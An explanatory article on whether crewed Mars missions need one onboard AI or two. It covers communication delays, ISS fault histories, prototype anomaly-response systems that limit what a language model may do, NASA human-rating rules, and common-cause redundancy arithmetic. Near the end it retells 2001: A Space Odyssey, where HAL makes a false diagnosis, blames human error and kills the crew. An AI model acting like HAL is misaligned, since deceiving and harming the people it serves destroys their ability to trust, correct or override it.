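# Artificial intelligence aboard crewed Mars missions: one system or two?

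## Why Mission Control cannot guide a Mars crew through an emergency

A crewed mission to Mars would last about three years and carry perhaps four to six people, in a ship that nobody could resupply on the way. On every human spaceflight so far, a large team on Earth has monitored the vehicle and helped the crew when something broke. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for the team to guide a crew through an emergency, so part of its work has to move aboard. Onboard AI will probably do some of that work, using learned models or automated reasoning to diagnose faults, plan repairs or advise the crew. Whether the ship should carry a second AI as a backup depends on how an onboard AI would fail, and on how often the second would fail at the same time as the first.

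No ship for a crewed Mars mission exists yet. NASA has not set a year for the first human landing, ECONEWS reported in September (2026, *NASA still has no year for the first human Mars landing*). President Trump restated the aim of sending astronauts to Mars "eventually" in a proclamation of 3 November 2026, but Dinner (2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*) found no new money or programme in it. SR-1 Freedom, the Mars craft that NASA plans to launch in late 2028, will carry three helicopters and no crew.

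SpaceX is building Starship, a giant reusable rocket, for the Moon and Mars. Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 (Dunn, *SpaceX launches Starship on its boldest test flight yet*), but it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before a Mars mission (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). The company had planned to send five Starships towards Mars at the end of 2026. It postponed those flights to work on NASA's Moon landing first, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sibnet.ru (*SpaceX отложила миссию к Марсу ради лунного полета*). SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, expects people to set off in five to seven years (Jin, 2026, *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*).

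The first crew may fly past Mars without landing. SpaceX has announced a private flyby led by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chun Wang, but has not given a date. The pass by Mars would take two hours, according to *This cryptocurrency billionaire will fly SpaceX's 1st private Starship to Mars*. BGR's *SpaceX Claims It's Sending Its First Private Starship To Mars (Eventually)* puts the whole trip at about two years. For most of that time, the crew would be too far away to hold a conversation with Earth.

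### Delay and blackout

The distance between Earth and Mars ranges from about 55 million to 400 million kilometres, according to Science News Explores' *Here's how to build an internet on Mars*. A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so it takes about 3 minutes to go one way when the planets are closest and 22 minutes when they are farthest apart. Better radio equipment cannot shorten this delay.

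A crew would spend much of the mission closer to the maximum signal delay than the minimum. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, computed the delay along four possible NASA routes leaving Earth in 2039. All four peaked at 21 to 22 minutes between day 400 and day 500, and a crew on a long stay at Mars would have a delay of 15 to 21 minutes throughout the stay. The delay is shorter early in the outbound trip. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, put it at 4 minutes after 90 days of travel. These are one-way times, so a question and its answer take at least twice as long, or at least 44 minutes when the delay is 22 minutes.

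Mission Control can also lose its link to Mars for weeks. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction, and charged particles around the Sun distort radio signals that pass near it. *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains that JPL engineers stop commanding their Mars robots at such times because a robot could act on a corrupted command. The 2023 pause lasted from 11 to 25 November, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023).

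McBrayer and colleagues found that the Sun would interrupt communication with Earth for about 13 days on long-stay routes, while the crew is at Mars. On short-stay routes the gap was 20 or 21 days and came about two months after the ship had left for home. Satellites at Mars could not relay signals then because they would be cut off too. These figures assume that the link fails once the line of sight passes within 2 degrees of the Sun, but the limit depends on the radio band. At 1 degree, the average gap at Mars would shrink to about 3 days, and at 3 degrees it would grow to about 20. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit, well ahead of or behind the planet, could pass signals around the Sun, but this would add about five minutes each way.

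When the Sun blocks communication with Earth, a rover can park and wait, but a crew has to go on living in the ship. NASA has begun to rehearse such blackouts on Earth. In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), the crew of a simulated Mars stay describe working through one that lasted two weeks.

### One failure by the clock

On 11 December 2013, a pump in the International Space Station's Cooling Loop A shut down automatically because the coolant had become too cold. Roughly half the station's equipment was at risk of overheating. Controllers in Houston started restoring the pump within minutes, while colleagues worked out what to switch off. The crew carried on with their normal day. After half an hour, the ground team saw that the loop was still too cold and began to suspect a valve. The repair eventually required a spacewalk.

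Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, replayed this failure as if it had happened on the way to Mars, with a delay of 20 minutes each way. Suppose the pump stops at 12:00, ship's time:

- 12:00: The first alarms sound. More than 30 will follow in half an hour, from several systems.
- 12:20: News of the first alarm reaches Houston.
- 12:30: The crew have restarted the pump, if all has gone well, and the readings now show a loop that is still too cold.
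- 12:40: The first possible answer from Earth arrives. It assumes that a controller replied instantly, and it describes the ship as it was at 12:00.
- 12:50: The 12:30 readings reach Houston.
- 13:10: The first possible advice about the valve arrives.

By 13:10 the crew could have lost the ship whether the pump was on or off. Critical equipment overheats when the pump is off, but running the pump with the valve jammed keeps dangerously cold fluid circulating, which could freeze a heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. Houston could not take over by remote control, because controllers would refuse to change the state of a ship based on old data.

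After the Apollo 13 explosion in 1970, controllers believed that one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the normal procedure for saving the navigation data took about 20. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) recounts from the transcripts how controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while talking with three astronauts at once. If messages had taken 20 minutes to reach Earth, the power would have run out before the call for help arrived.

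Both replays are desk exercises, and no crew has ever handled such a failure with such a delay. But the most important result here depends only on arithmetic. It is less certain what the crew could do by themselves in those 40 minutes, and the 2022 paper calls its own timeline, in which they get everything right, optimistic.

### What the ground does now

The space station has about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, covering 22 specialities and with some 660 years of console experience between them (Vera 2025, *From Space to Street*). Other papers from the same NASA group give a figure of 80 or more experts, probably because they include supporting engineers. The controllers talk the crew through procedures, catch mistakes and advise when a step gives an unexpected result. They also watch the telemetry, the stream of measurements from the ship, and monitor the automatic systems.

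Flight controllers also diagnose faults, which is the hardest part of their work to replace. Vera lists what a controller weighs: how long until the fault takes effect, what the next worst outcome would be, whether one cause explains several symptoms, and what other evidence would confirm it. The written procedures do not go that far because they are "one failure deep", meaning that they cover a single fault, and the crew has no procedure to follow if a second occurs on top of it.

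In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station. Wu recounts in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* that mission teams on the ground restored four of them by running test firings while the crew flew the capsule manually.

Parisi and colleagues reviewed Apollo and space station incidents to estimate how much the ground can still help at a given communication delay. At a round trip of 5 to 10 seconds, the ground starts to lose the ability to stop a mistake in progress. Between one and five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, the ground can no longer manage the state of the ship and can only help with analysis and long-range planning. Parisi and colleagues call these thresholds notional, but a Mars crew would be past the last of them for most of the trip.

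NASA calls this way of running a mission Earth-independent operations, though the name overstates the independence a little. The crew and the ship handle whatever is urgent, and Mission Control handles everything that can wait. NASA has asked industry for onboard AI that would support crew-led anomaly response, though Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* notes that the request was for planning only.

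Opinion on how much of Mission Control's work AI could take over has shifted. *Extreme Problem Solving* (McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, 2021) ruled out a "Mission Control in a box" because people solved unfamiliar problems better than any existing technology. That judgement is five years old, a long time in AI. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) raises the possibility of AI agents serving astronauts as a virtual support team.

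### How often something breaks

The Apollo flights had 362 anomalies, of which Vera counts 35 as significant incidents, about 3 per mission. For the space station, Vera reports an average of 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. The station also averages about 29 Class 2 alarms a year, which require immediate action by the crew or ground to prevent injury, death or damage.

At the station's rate of 1.7 urgent incidents a year, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. This is a rough estimate at best, partly because the count depends on who classifies the incidents. McTigue and colleagues found 67 high-priority anomalies on the station from 2002 to 2019 and classed 18 as urgent, or one a year. Vera lists 68, apparently also from the station, and classes 33 as urgent. The lower count gives three urgent incidents per Mars mission instead of five.

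The station is also a poor stand-in for a Mars ship. It is bigger and older, and cargo ships bring it spare parts, while a Mars ship would be a new design whose early faults had not yet been found. Apollo is no better a guide, because its incident rate is probably too high. Three incidents in a flight of under two weeks would scale up to more than 200 in three years, which is hard to believe, since most Apollo flights included a Moon landing in that short time.

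Still, a three-year mission would very likely have at least one urgent incident. If such incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is *e*<sup>−5.1</sup>, or 0.6%, at Vera's rate, and *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, at the lower one. According to Vera, once a ship is three to four weeks out, getting back takes a year.

### Flight software, fault protection and onboard AI

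Spacecraft already operate partly on their own. Conventional flight software steers the ship, regulates temperature and executes commands. Its code is fixed, so engineers can work out in advance what it will do with a given input. Part of this software is fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), which checks readings against limits, cuts off a faulty part and restores the function, for instance by switching to a spare. Some automatic responses stop at safing, a pre-approved action that puts the ship in a safe state before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

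The pump shutdown of 2013 was a protective response of this kind. The pump stopped because the loop got too cold. This protected the loop from freezing but left half the station without proper cooling, and the rule could not identify a stuck valve. On the station, ground controllers handle the problems that automatic responses leave unresolved. At Mars, Vera adds a crew response, supported by physics-based models, rule-based AI and machine learning.

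Onboard AI should help the crew when Mission Control cannot. It could combine 30 alarms into one explanation that no programmer wrote in advance. Because its explanations are not written in advance, nobody can list all the wrong ones it might produce. Designers therefore have to decide its authority to carry out actions that change the ship separately from its ability to propose them. An AI that may only propose actions can still mislead the crew, but a person has a chance to stop the mistake.

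### What a second system protects against

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by carrying more than one, much as a person might set two alarm clocks. The terms they use also apply to paired systems, which are two onboard AIs able to do the same job.

Someone with an early flight might set two electric alarm clocks of the same model. This is identical redundancy, which means having two copies of the same hardware and, in a computer, the same software. The second clock helps if the first one breaks, but a power cut stops both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate units. Replacing one of the clocks with a wind-up model gives dissimilar redundancy, a backup built differently from the primary, so one alarm still rings during a power cut.

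Two alarm clocks with no parts in common will both ring an hour late on the night the clocks go forward unless someone resets them, so a traveler who sets both can still miss a flight. When two systems fail on the same input, for whatever reason, they have a coincident failure, which may be the kind to worry about with AI. Two models from different companies, running on different processors, could both misread a pattern of spacecraft alarms that appeared in neither one's training data.

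How a system fails also matters. A clock that runs slow as its battery fades is worse than one that goes blank, because the owner of the blank clock knows to look for another. Engineers call a system fail-silent if it stops all output when it detects an internal error, so that it sends no wrong command. The computers of NASA's Orion capsule work this way. A processor can compare its results with those of a twin and shut down when they differ, but this check can't catch a confident wrong diagnosis computed without error on healthy hardware, because the results would match.

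A second AI might catch a wrong diagnosis by disagreeing with it. But the disagreement alone would not show which AI is wrong, so someone aboard would have to decide. Three systems would allow majority voting, in which the ship acts on the answer most of them give.

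## How an onboard AI would handle an emergency

Engineers have designed several onboard AIs for emergencies and built prototypes of some. The prototypes can show whether the parts of such a system work together and how its designers divide decisions between software and crew. Most have run only in simulations, so they don't establish how often the AI would be right aboard a real ship.

### Seconds, hours and days

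How much a ship has to do by itself depends mainly on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, calls this the time to criticality. It runs from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects the ship, assuming neither the crew nor the ground steps in.

| Time to criticality | Who acts | Typical actions |
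|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Fixed code | Safing, such as stopping a pump or closing vents |
| Minutes to hours | The crew, with onboard AI | Finding the cause, choosing a response, making repairs |
| Days or longer | The crew, with Mission Control | Analysing data, writing new procedures, replanning |

Designers can sometimes make a fault take longer to do harm, so that a person has time to think. Badger recommends doing this with simpler connections between subsystems and more robust materials.

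Vera describes work shifting from the ground to the ship in three stages: the space station today, missions around the Moon, and Mars. NASA slides show Houston keeping nearly full command of the station. At Mars, onboard systems would automate whatever they safely could, and the crew would act as sensors and problem solvers.

Astronauts on the space station often take samples and readings by hand, but according to Badger nearly all the data analysis happens on the ground. For a Mars mission, that analysis has to move onboard.

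A little of this work has already moved to the crew. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a seven-month trial in which space station astronauts managed a water-quality analyser themselves, using software that planned its use and diagnosed its faults. The crew and software together succeeded 88% of the time. That rate may be good enough for a water analyser, but it would be too low for a toxic leak.

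### The false ammonia alarm of 2015

The station's outer cooling loops carry toxic ammonia, and its inner loops carry water. Heat passes from the water to the ammonia in heat exchangers outside the hull. If the barrier between the two fluids broke, ammonia could enter the water loop and then the cabin.

On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated an ammonia leak. The station's software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules, according to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. The crew went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and shut the hatch behind them. They tested the air there and found no ammonia.

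The alarm was false, and controllers traced it to a computer that relays sensor readings from one of the modules (Harding, 2015, *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*). The computer had reported a 15 percent jump in the amount of fluid in a water loop's reserve tank, as if ammonia were leaking into the loop. Two seconds after the alarm, three of the computer's cards failed their self-tests, and controllers could no longer see the tank level.

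Controllers let the crew back in after a short time, but sent them out again when the cabin pressure rose, which seemed to confirm a leak. Shutting off the ventilation would also raise the pressure, and controllers later concluded that their own response to the alarm had caused the rise. The only monitor that could have checked the closed section for ammonia while the crew were away was unplugged.

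Controllers settled the matter by restarting the water loop and the faulty computer, which then showed a normal tank level. The crew went back in wearing masks and found no ammonia. They had been out for 9 hours according to the flight directors, or 10 according to the times in NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). In 9 hours, a Mars crew at the longest communication delay would have time to ask Houston 12 questions if they waited for each answer before asking the next.

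An onboard AI would have had to read the pressure rise correctly. A new observation changes the odds of a leak according to how much likelier that observation is with a leak than without one:

odds after = odds before × *P*(pressure rise | leak) / *P*(pressure rise | no leak)

Suppose the odds of a leak were 1 to 4. If the AI's model treated a pressure rise as 20 times more likely with a leak than without one, seeing a rise would change the odds to 5 to 1. If the model took into account that the ventilation was off, a rise would be about equally likely with or without a leak, and the odds would stay at 1 to 4. These numbers are invented, but Houston, with a full team at the consoles, failed for a while to account for the ventilation.

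### The same alarm on the way to Mars

Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, rework this alarm for a ship in transit to Mars. Their design has a language model at the centre of a set of separate programs. The model, which they call the orchestrator, talks with the crew and proposes which program to use next. The response would run as follows:

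1. The alarm sounds, and fixed code that engineers approved in advance closes the ventilation. The orchestrator tells the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is there.
2. The orchestrator asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd noises before leaving. The system stores the crew's exact words along with a structured version of them. Nobody has to go back in to look.
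3. A diagnostic program ranks three hypotheses: a real leak, a false reading from a sensor or data unit, and some other cooling fault. If the crew noticed nothing, a real leak becomes less likely, but the module stays closed because a mistake could be deadly.
4. A free-flying robot already inside the closed module goes to the heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. Its instructions include a time limit and conditions for stopping.
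5. The robot finds no ammonia, and a check of the local data unit turns up an inconsistency. The false reading moves to the top of the ranking. The orchestrator explains which observations changed the order, and warns that clean air in one spot does not make the whole cabin safe.
6. Another program retrieves a tested procedure for restarting the data unit. The crew approve it, fixed code carries it out, and the alarming reading clears.
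7. The module stays closed until a separate measurement of the cabin air comes back clean and the crew confirm that they accept it.

The robot does what the unplugged monitor could not do in 2015. Badger had already proposed studying robots as mobile sensors, since moving some types of sensor around a ship may cost less than installing them everywhere.

### What the language model may not do

Lopez-Francos and colleagues separate epistemic actions, which gather information, from operational actions, which change the ship or commit the crew to a serious step. The orchestrator may choose epistemic actions from a fixed list, such as asking the crew a question, fetching data or sending the robot. A separate authority layer checks every request, and in the prototype it blocked a person from entering the closed module. Fixed code carries out operational actions, which need the crew's approval unless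 they are safing actions that engineers have approved in advance.

Some actions are both operational and diagnostic. Restarting the data unit changes the ship, but it also tests whether the unit caused the alarm. The design treats the restart as operational, so the crew have to approve it. Requiring approval does little harm when the crew are awake and the module is already closed, but it could do more in a fault like the 2013 pump failure, where controllers began to suspect the valve only after they had restarted the pump.

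A separate program, not the language model, keeps the official record of the ship's state. It stores each piece of evidence with its source, time, place and quality. Every step also goes into a log that the system can add to but not rewrite, so Mission Control can review it later.

The reason is that language models can hallucinate, which means producing a plausible statement with no basis in fact. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an astronaut who asks how to fix a part on a spacewalk and gets invented steps, stated as confidently as correct ones. If the conversation served as the record, every later step could rely on one invented sentence, such as "all crew are clear", as fact.

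Conversation also blurs differences that matter in an emergency. The official record has separate entries for a measurement that nobody took, one that failed and one that found nothing, but in casual speech all three can become "no ammonia found". In 2015, only a measurement that found nothing would have been reassuring, and the unplugged monitor had taken no measurement.

The orchestrator is also not allowed to set the confidence of a diagnosis, check its own permissions or declare the emergency over. It can still waste time or ask the wrong questions if it hallucinates. The crew's approval protects them only as far as they understand what they are approving.

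### What the demonstration showed

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype on a desktop computer, using Gemma 4, an open-weight language model with 26 billion parameters. A small robot spoke with the crew, and a mobile robot found its own way to a mock heat exchanger and photographed it. In the run they describe, the whole sequence worked from the alarm to the final check. This shows that the parts can work together and that the limits on authority can be built into working software.

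The work by Lopez-Francos and colleagues does not show that the system diagnoses faults better than a crew with a checklist, because they did not measure diagnostic accuracy or crew performance. They used synthetic ship data, a simulated ammonia reading, and a mobile robot in place of one that could fly. They left for future work any tests with the kind of missing, delayed or conflicting evidence that made the real alarm hard to interpret.

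The demonstration also included the right answer among its three hypotheses from the start. A conventional program, not the language model, ranks the hypotheses, and engineers presumably have to supply the causes it considers. If so, the design handles a known list of faults more flexibly than ordinary FDIR, but both could fail on a fault that nobody listed. For now, the design mainly improves coordination by getting the right question to the right person or robot and keeping track of the answer.

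### METIS and CASE

METIS, the Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System, would give software more autonomy. Bensch and colleagues describe it as an assistant that would eventually do all of ground control's current work aboard the ship. One software agent monitors the telemetry and passes anomalies to a second, which searches for a similar past case and adapts its solution. A third agent changes the mission timeline to fit the solution, and a fourth executes the new plan. The developers have tested some components on real data from the space station's Columbus module.

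If METIS finds no suitable past case, it refers the problem to the ground. This is sensible on the station, but a Mars crew would have to wait for a reply in the emergencies where they most needed help, the urgent and unfamiliar ones. A new ship would also start with few past cases of its own.

Bensch and colleagues propose adding a language model that draws on manuals and live telemetry and shows the crew the passages behind each answer. This would make it easier to catch an invented instruction, but it would help less if the model cited a real passage about a different fault.

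CASE, a "cognitive architecture for space agents", relies on older methods. Choi (2018), in *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive*, describes its three layers. The bottom layer runs the hardware continuously. The middle one carries out routine procedures, such as connecting power to batteries or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The top one plans the day and reschedules it when there is a problem such as a gas leak or a dust storm. All three use a database that can draw simple inferences, such as that the tools inside a toolbox have moved when someone moves the toolbox to the crew quarters.

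CASE ran a simulated planetary base for about four hours. It shares each plan with people and waits for their consent before acting. Its lead developer, Pete Bonasso, told Choi that colleagues were not worried about losing control of it because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do." That reasoning is fair for a planner that works through written procedures, but it does not apply to a language model.

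NASA has tested a similar planner on a simulated habitat with no crew aboard. Frank describes how this planner, called a vehicle system manager, ran the habitat through a 55-minute eclipse, when the solar panels produce no power. It monitored 208 readings, could detect and respond to 159 faults, and made a new plan every five minutes or whenever a fault occurred. A related fault model for the Orion capsule covers about 5,000 faults. Such systems are far easier to check than a language model because engineers can read the list of faults they cover, but that list can't include every possible fault.

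### What NASA's safety rules require

A Mars ship carrying NASA astronauts would have to meet the agency's human-rating rules, which NASA uses to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough for people. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the current version for missions beyond low Earth orbit. An older directive, which NASA still lists, governs Orion and its rocket. The 2024 rules cover crews that NASA sends or sponsors, so they probably wouldn't apply to a purely private flight such as Chun Wang's flyby.

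The failure tolerance rule requires the ship to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, which includes a death or permanent disability among the crew. Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and other emergency equipment do not count towards this. Engineers may choose similar or dissimilar redundancy, but Bayt warns that redundancy alone does not satisfy the rule. If the crew could die because the onboard AI stopped working, the ship would need another way to do the AI's job. This would not have to be a second AI, as simpler software or a manual procedure might do if it worked in time.

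Bayt calls common-cause software failure the "most insidious" kind, because it can disable every computer that runs the same program. The preferred remedy is a backup that can do the whole job, possibly with different software. If there is time before the hazard becomes catastrophic, the crew may instead restart or repair the software. If neither is practical, the programme can ask NASA's safety authorities to accept the risk.

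The rules also require a way to limit the damage when critical software fails, because nobody can prove that a complex program never will. Failures include wrong outputs as well as crashes. This rule would clearly cover an AI that could make changes to the ship's systems, and it might also cover one that only gave advice, if the crew relied on that advice in an emergency.

The ship must be able to keep the crew alive without any communication with Earth. NASA's goal is for this to cover every emergency, though each programme decides how far to go towards that goal. Bayt allows an exception for slow hazards if the crew can return safely to Earth in another spacecraft, but a crew in transit to Mars could not do that.

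The crew must be able to override high-level automation by hand, except where switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The ship must also tolerate at least one mistaken action by an operator, even after something else has failed. An AI could help by questioning a dangerous command, as long as it could not refuse the crew's override.

### When nobody can approve

The division of authority between AI and crew works as long as someone is awake to exercise it. If everyone is asleep, the ship can wake someone, because Bayt requires alarms for critical faults to reach the crew wherever they are. Safing can also give the crew more time to respond. But toxic gas could leave the whole crew unconscious.

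Suppose the ammonia leak is real this time and the crew collapse before they reach the safe area. The only way to stop the leak is to dump the loop's ammonia into space. The ship carries no replacement, so it would have to fly on with one cooling loop instead of two.

In Lopez-Francos and colleagues' design, the AI could dump the ammonia only if engineers had approved that action in advance as part of safing. When a crew is aboard, a person must approve any other action of consequence. On an empty ship, software may carry out only actions that are reversible and approved in advance. Neither rule quite fits a ship whose crew is unconscious. Bayt recognises that the crew will sometimes be unavailable and expects people elsewhere, probably in Mission Control, to operate the ship remotely, but at Mars their commands could arrive too late.

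The argument for giving the AI more authority is that waiting can also kill the crew. Suppose that dumping the ammonia leaves the ship with a single cooling loop, which carries a 10% chance of losing the crew later, and that a real leak will certainly kill them unless the ammonia is dumped. Dumping it is then safer whenever the chance of a real leak is above 10%.

NASA already accepts some automatic actions that nobody can undo. Its general human-rating standard requires a crewed spacecraft to start an abort automatically if it detects that its launch rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person would react too slowly (NASA, 2023). Fixed code can take such actions in emergencies that engineers foresaw, but only the AI could work out a response if an unforeseen emergency disabled the crew.

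The AI would estimate the probability of a leak from its own diagnosis, which could be wrong. In 2015, an AI that took the pressure rise as confirmation would have put the chance far above 10%, and the station would have lost a cooling loop because of a computer fault. Real leaks with an unconscious crew would also be very rare. If a mission had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a leak and a 1 in 100 chance that the AI would wrongly diagnose one, only 1 in 11 of these diagnoses (9%) would be right. That is just below the 10% threshold, so the crew would be slightly safer if the AI could not act. With half as many false diagnoses, the crew would be safer if it could.

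A launch abort is easier to automate than an emergency on a Mars mission. Engineers choose beforehand which measurements will trigger it, and the crew can normally inhibit it. The danger also lasts only minutes, whereas an AI aboard a Mars ship could make a mistake at any time over three years.

Nobody has measured the false-diagnosis rate of an AI in such an emergency, and the nearest tests are not encouraging. In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues gave three language models ten anomalies from missions that ranged from satellites to underwater minesweepers. The best model made the right decision for eight of them. These were open-weight models, well behind today's best, and with only ten scenarios, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

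UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a benchmark of more than 600 spacewalk tasks. Language models were good at recalling procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. Newer models would probably do better, but an unforeseen emergency calls for the skills on which the tested models were weaker.

The ship would also need a reliable way to tell that the crew were incapacitated. If the AI gained authority whenever nobody answered, a broken microphone could give it control. The evidence rules of Lopez-Francos and colleagues would help, because silence would be recorded as missing evidence rather than as proof that everyone was unconscious. Body sensors could add evidence, though they can fail too.

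For now, the stronger case is for a short list of irreversible actions that engineers approve before launch and that fixed code carries out only when several independent measurements agree. The AI could gather some of those measurements and keep trying to wake the crew. With this arrangement, a crew might die in an emergency that nobody foresaw but a good AI could have handled, and that risk will be harder to defend as the models improve. A second AI might take the place of the missing human approver, but its agreement would be weak evidence that an action was right if both AIs tended to make the same mistakes.

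## The arithmetic of one, two and three systems

The case for carrying a second onboard AI to Mars rests on four premises:

1. One AI may fail when the crew need it. AI that has flown in space provides some evidence for this, and so do the mistakes of AI agents on Earth.
2. A second AI would seldom fail at the same time. The record of backup computers in spacecraft bears on this, as do experiments that give different AI models the same tasks.
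3. The crew could tell which AI to trust when the two disagree. The best evidence comes from studies of people working with AI advisers.
4. The gain in safety would outweigh the cost in mass, power, upkeep and complexity. Much of that cost depends on the hardware an AI needs in space.

A second AI could do two jobs. It could replace an AI that has stopped working, in which case the crew would easily know which one to trust, because the failed one would be blank. It could also expose an AI that is running normally but has made a wrong diagnosis. The third premise is essential for catching a wrong diagnosis but hardly matters for replacement.

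Nobody knows how often an AI would fail aboard a Mars ship, and theory can't establish that rate or any of the other premises. But it can show how much a second AI would help at any given failure rate, and which assumptions affect the result most.

### Replacing an AI that has stopped

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of failing permanently during the mission, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If a second AI has the same chance and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

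Real failures are rarely that independent, since a power surge or a software bug could disable both AIs. The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define beta (β) as the fraction of a unit's failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every unit. If each unit fails with probability *F*, then:

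*P*(both fail) ≈ β*F* + [(1 − β)*F*]²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers two separate failures in the same mission. With *F* at 10% and β at 0.1, the terms are 1% and 0.8%, so both AIs fail in about 1.8% of missions. With β at 0.5, the terms are 5% and 0.25%, so both fail in about 5.3%. For three AIs, the quantity in the second term is cubed instead of squared.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | One AI fails | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
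|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second unit. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, found the same pattern for a hypothetical data line aboard a spacecraft. One line failed 1 time in 1,000, two lines both failed 1 time in 14,300, and a third line improved this only to 1 in 24,300. Harden took the data on common-cause failures from nuclear power plants because the space industry had too little of its own.

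A possible guide to β for an onboard AI is the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. It gives between 0.5% and 5% for the units that do the computing, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. The share of failures with a common cause has been higher in space hardware. The NASA engineer Harry Jones, in *Design for Reliability (DfR) in Space Life Support*, cites a review of 473 anomalies on Space Shuttle flights, of which 11% had a common cause. For the space station's oxygen generator, the share was about 50%.

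Jones attributes the oxygen generator's poor record partly to there being only one working unit, in space, where engineers could not easily test or redesign it. An onboard AI would be just as new, but engineers could run thousands of copies of its software on Earth before launch. That should reveal many shared faults, though only those that the tests trigger. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, estimates that β is above 5% for most of the AI-controlled machines whose makers claim redundancy. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on public descriptions of the machines instead of failure records.

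An identical copy can protect against software bugs even though it has the same ones, because many bugs appear only when events coincide in a particular way and vanish when the program tries again. *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) quotes an experiment that examined the error logs of several dozen computer systems. Each ran a program as a pair of processes, and when one process detected a fault, it stopped and the other retried the operation. Only 1 of 132 software faults also made the second process fail.

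That is a very good result for identical redundancy, equivalent to a β of under 1%, but it applies only to faults that the software detected itself. A process that produced a wrong answer without detecting a fault would not have handed over to its partner, so it would not have been counted.

Common causes account for a larger share of a pair's failures as each unit becomes more reliable. If an AI failed in only 1% of missions, with β still at 0.1, a pair would fail in about 0.11%, and common causes would account for more than nine-tenths of those failures. The central point of *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) is that no number of units can bring the failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures.

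Jones suggests that life support on a Mars mission should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the crew. If the ship's AI had to meet the same target, and a tenth of each system's failures had a common cause, each system's chance of failing during the mission would have to be below 1%, however many systems the ship carried. An advisory AI might not need to be so reliable, because its loss would kill the crew only in an emergency they could not handle without it.

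### Exposing an AI that is wrong

A disagreement between two AIs does not show which one is wrong. If each AI misdiagnoses 10% of emergencies, independently of the other, both will be right in 81% of emergencies, both will be wrong in 1%, and exactly one will be wrong in the other 18%.

If the crew settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would choose the wrong AI in half of that 18%, or 9% of emergencies. Both AIs are wrong in another 1%, so the crew would follow a wrong diagnosis in 10% of emergencies, the same as with one AI.

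So the benefit depends on how well the crew choose. If they picked the right AI in 80% of disagreements, they would follow a wrong diagnosis in 4.6% of emergencies. If they picked the right one in 30%, perhaps because the wrong AI gave a more persuasive explanation, the figure would rise to 13.6%, and they would be safer with one system.

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) contains a disagreement of this kind that works well as a thought experiment. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a ship on its way to Jupiter, predicts that part of the ship's antenna will fail within three days. The astronauts bring the part inside, test it and find nothing wrong. Mission Control then tells them that an identical computer on Earth has found HAL's prediction to be wrong, and HAL blames human error for the discrepancy.

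A vote can't settle this, because it would be tied one to one. The part itself is better evidence. It passed its tests, and the astronauts agree to put it back and see whether it fails. A good way to settle a disagreement between AIs is to find a prediction on which they differ and check it against the ship. In the film, HAL starts killing the crew before the test is complete.

During the 2015 ammonia alarm, a robot with an ammonia sensor could have helped settle a disagreement this way. Some emergencies won't leave time for a test, and in others the test will be dangerous, for example when the only way to check whether a valve has jammed is to run cold fluid through it.

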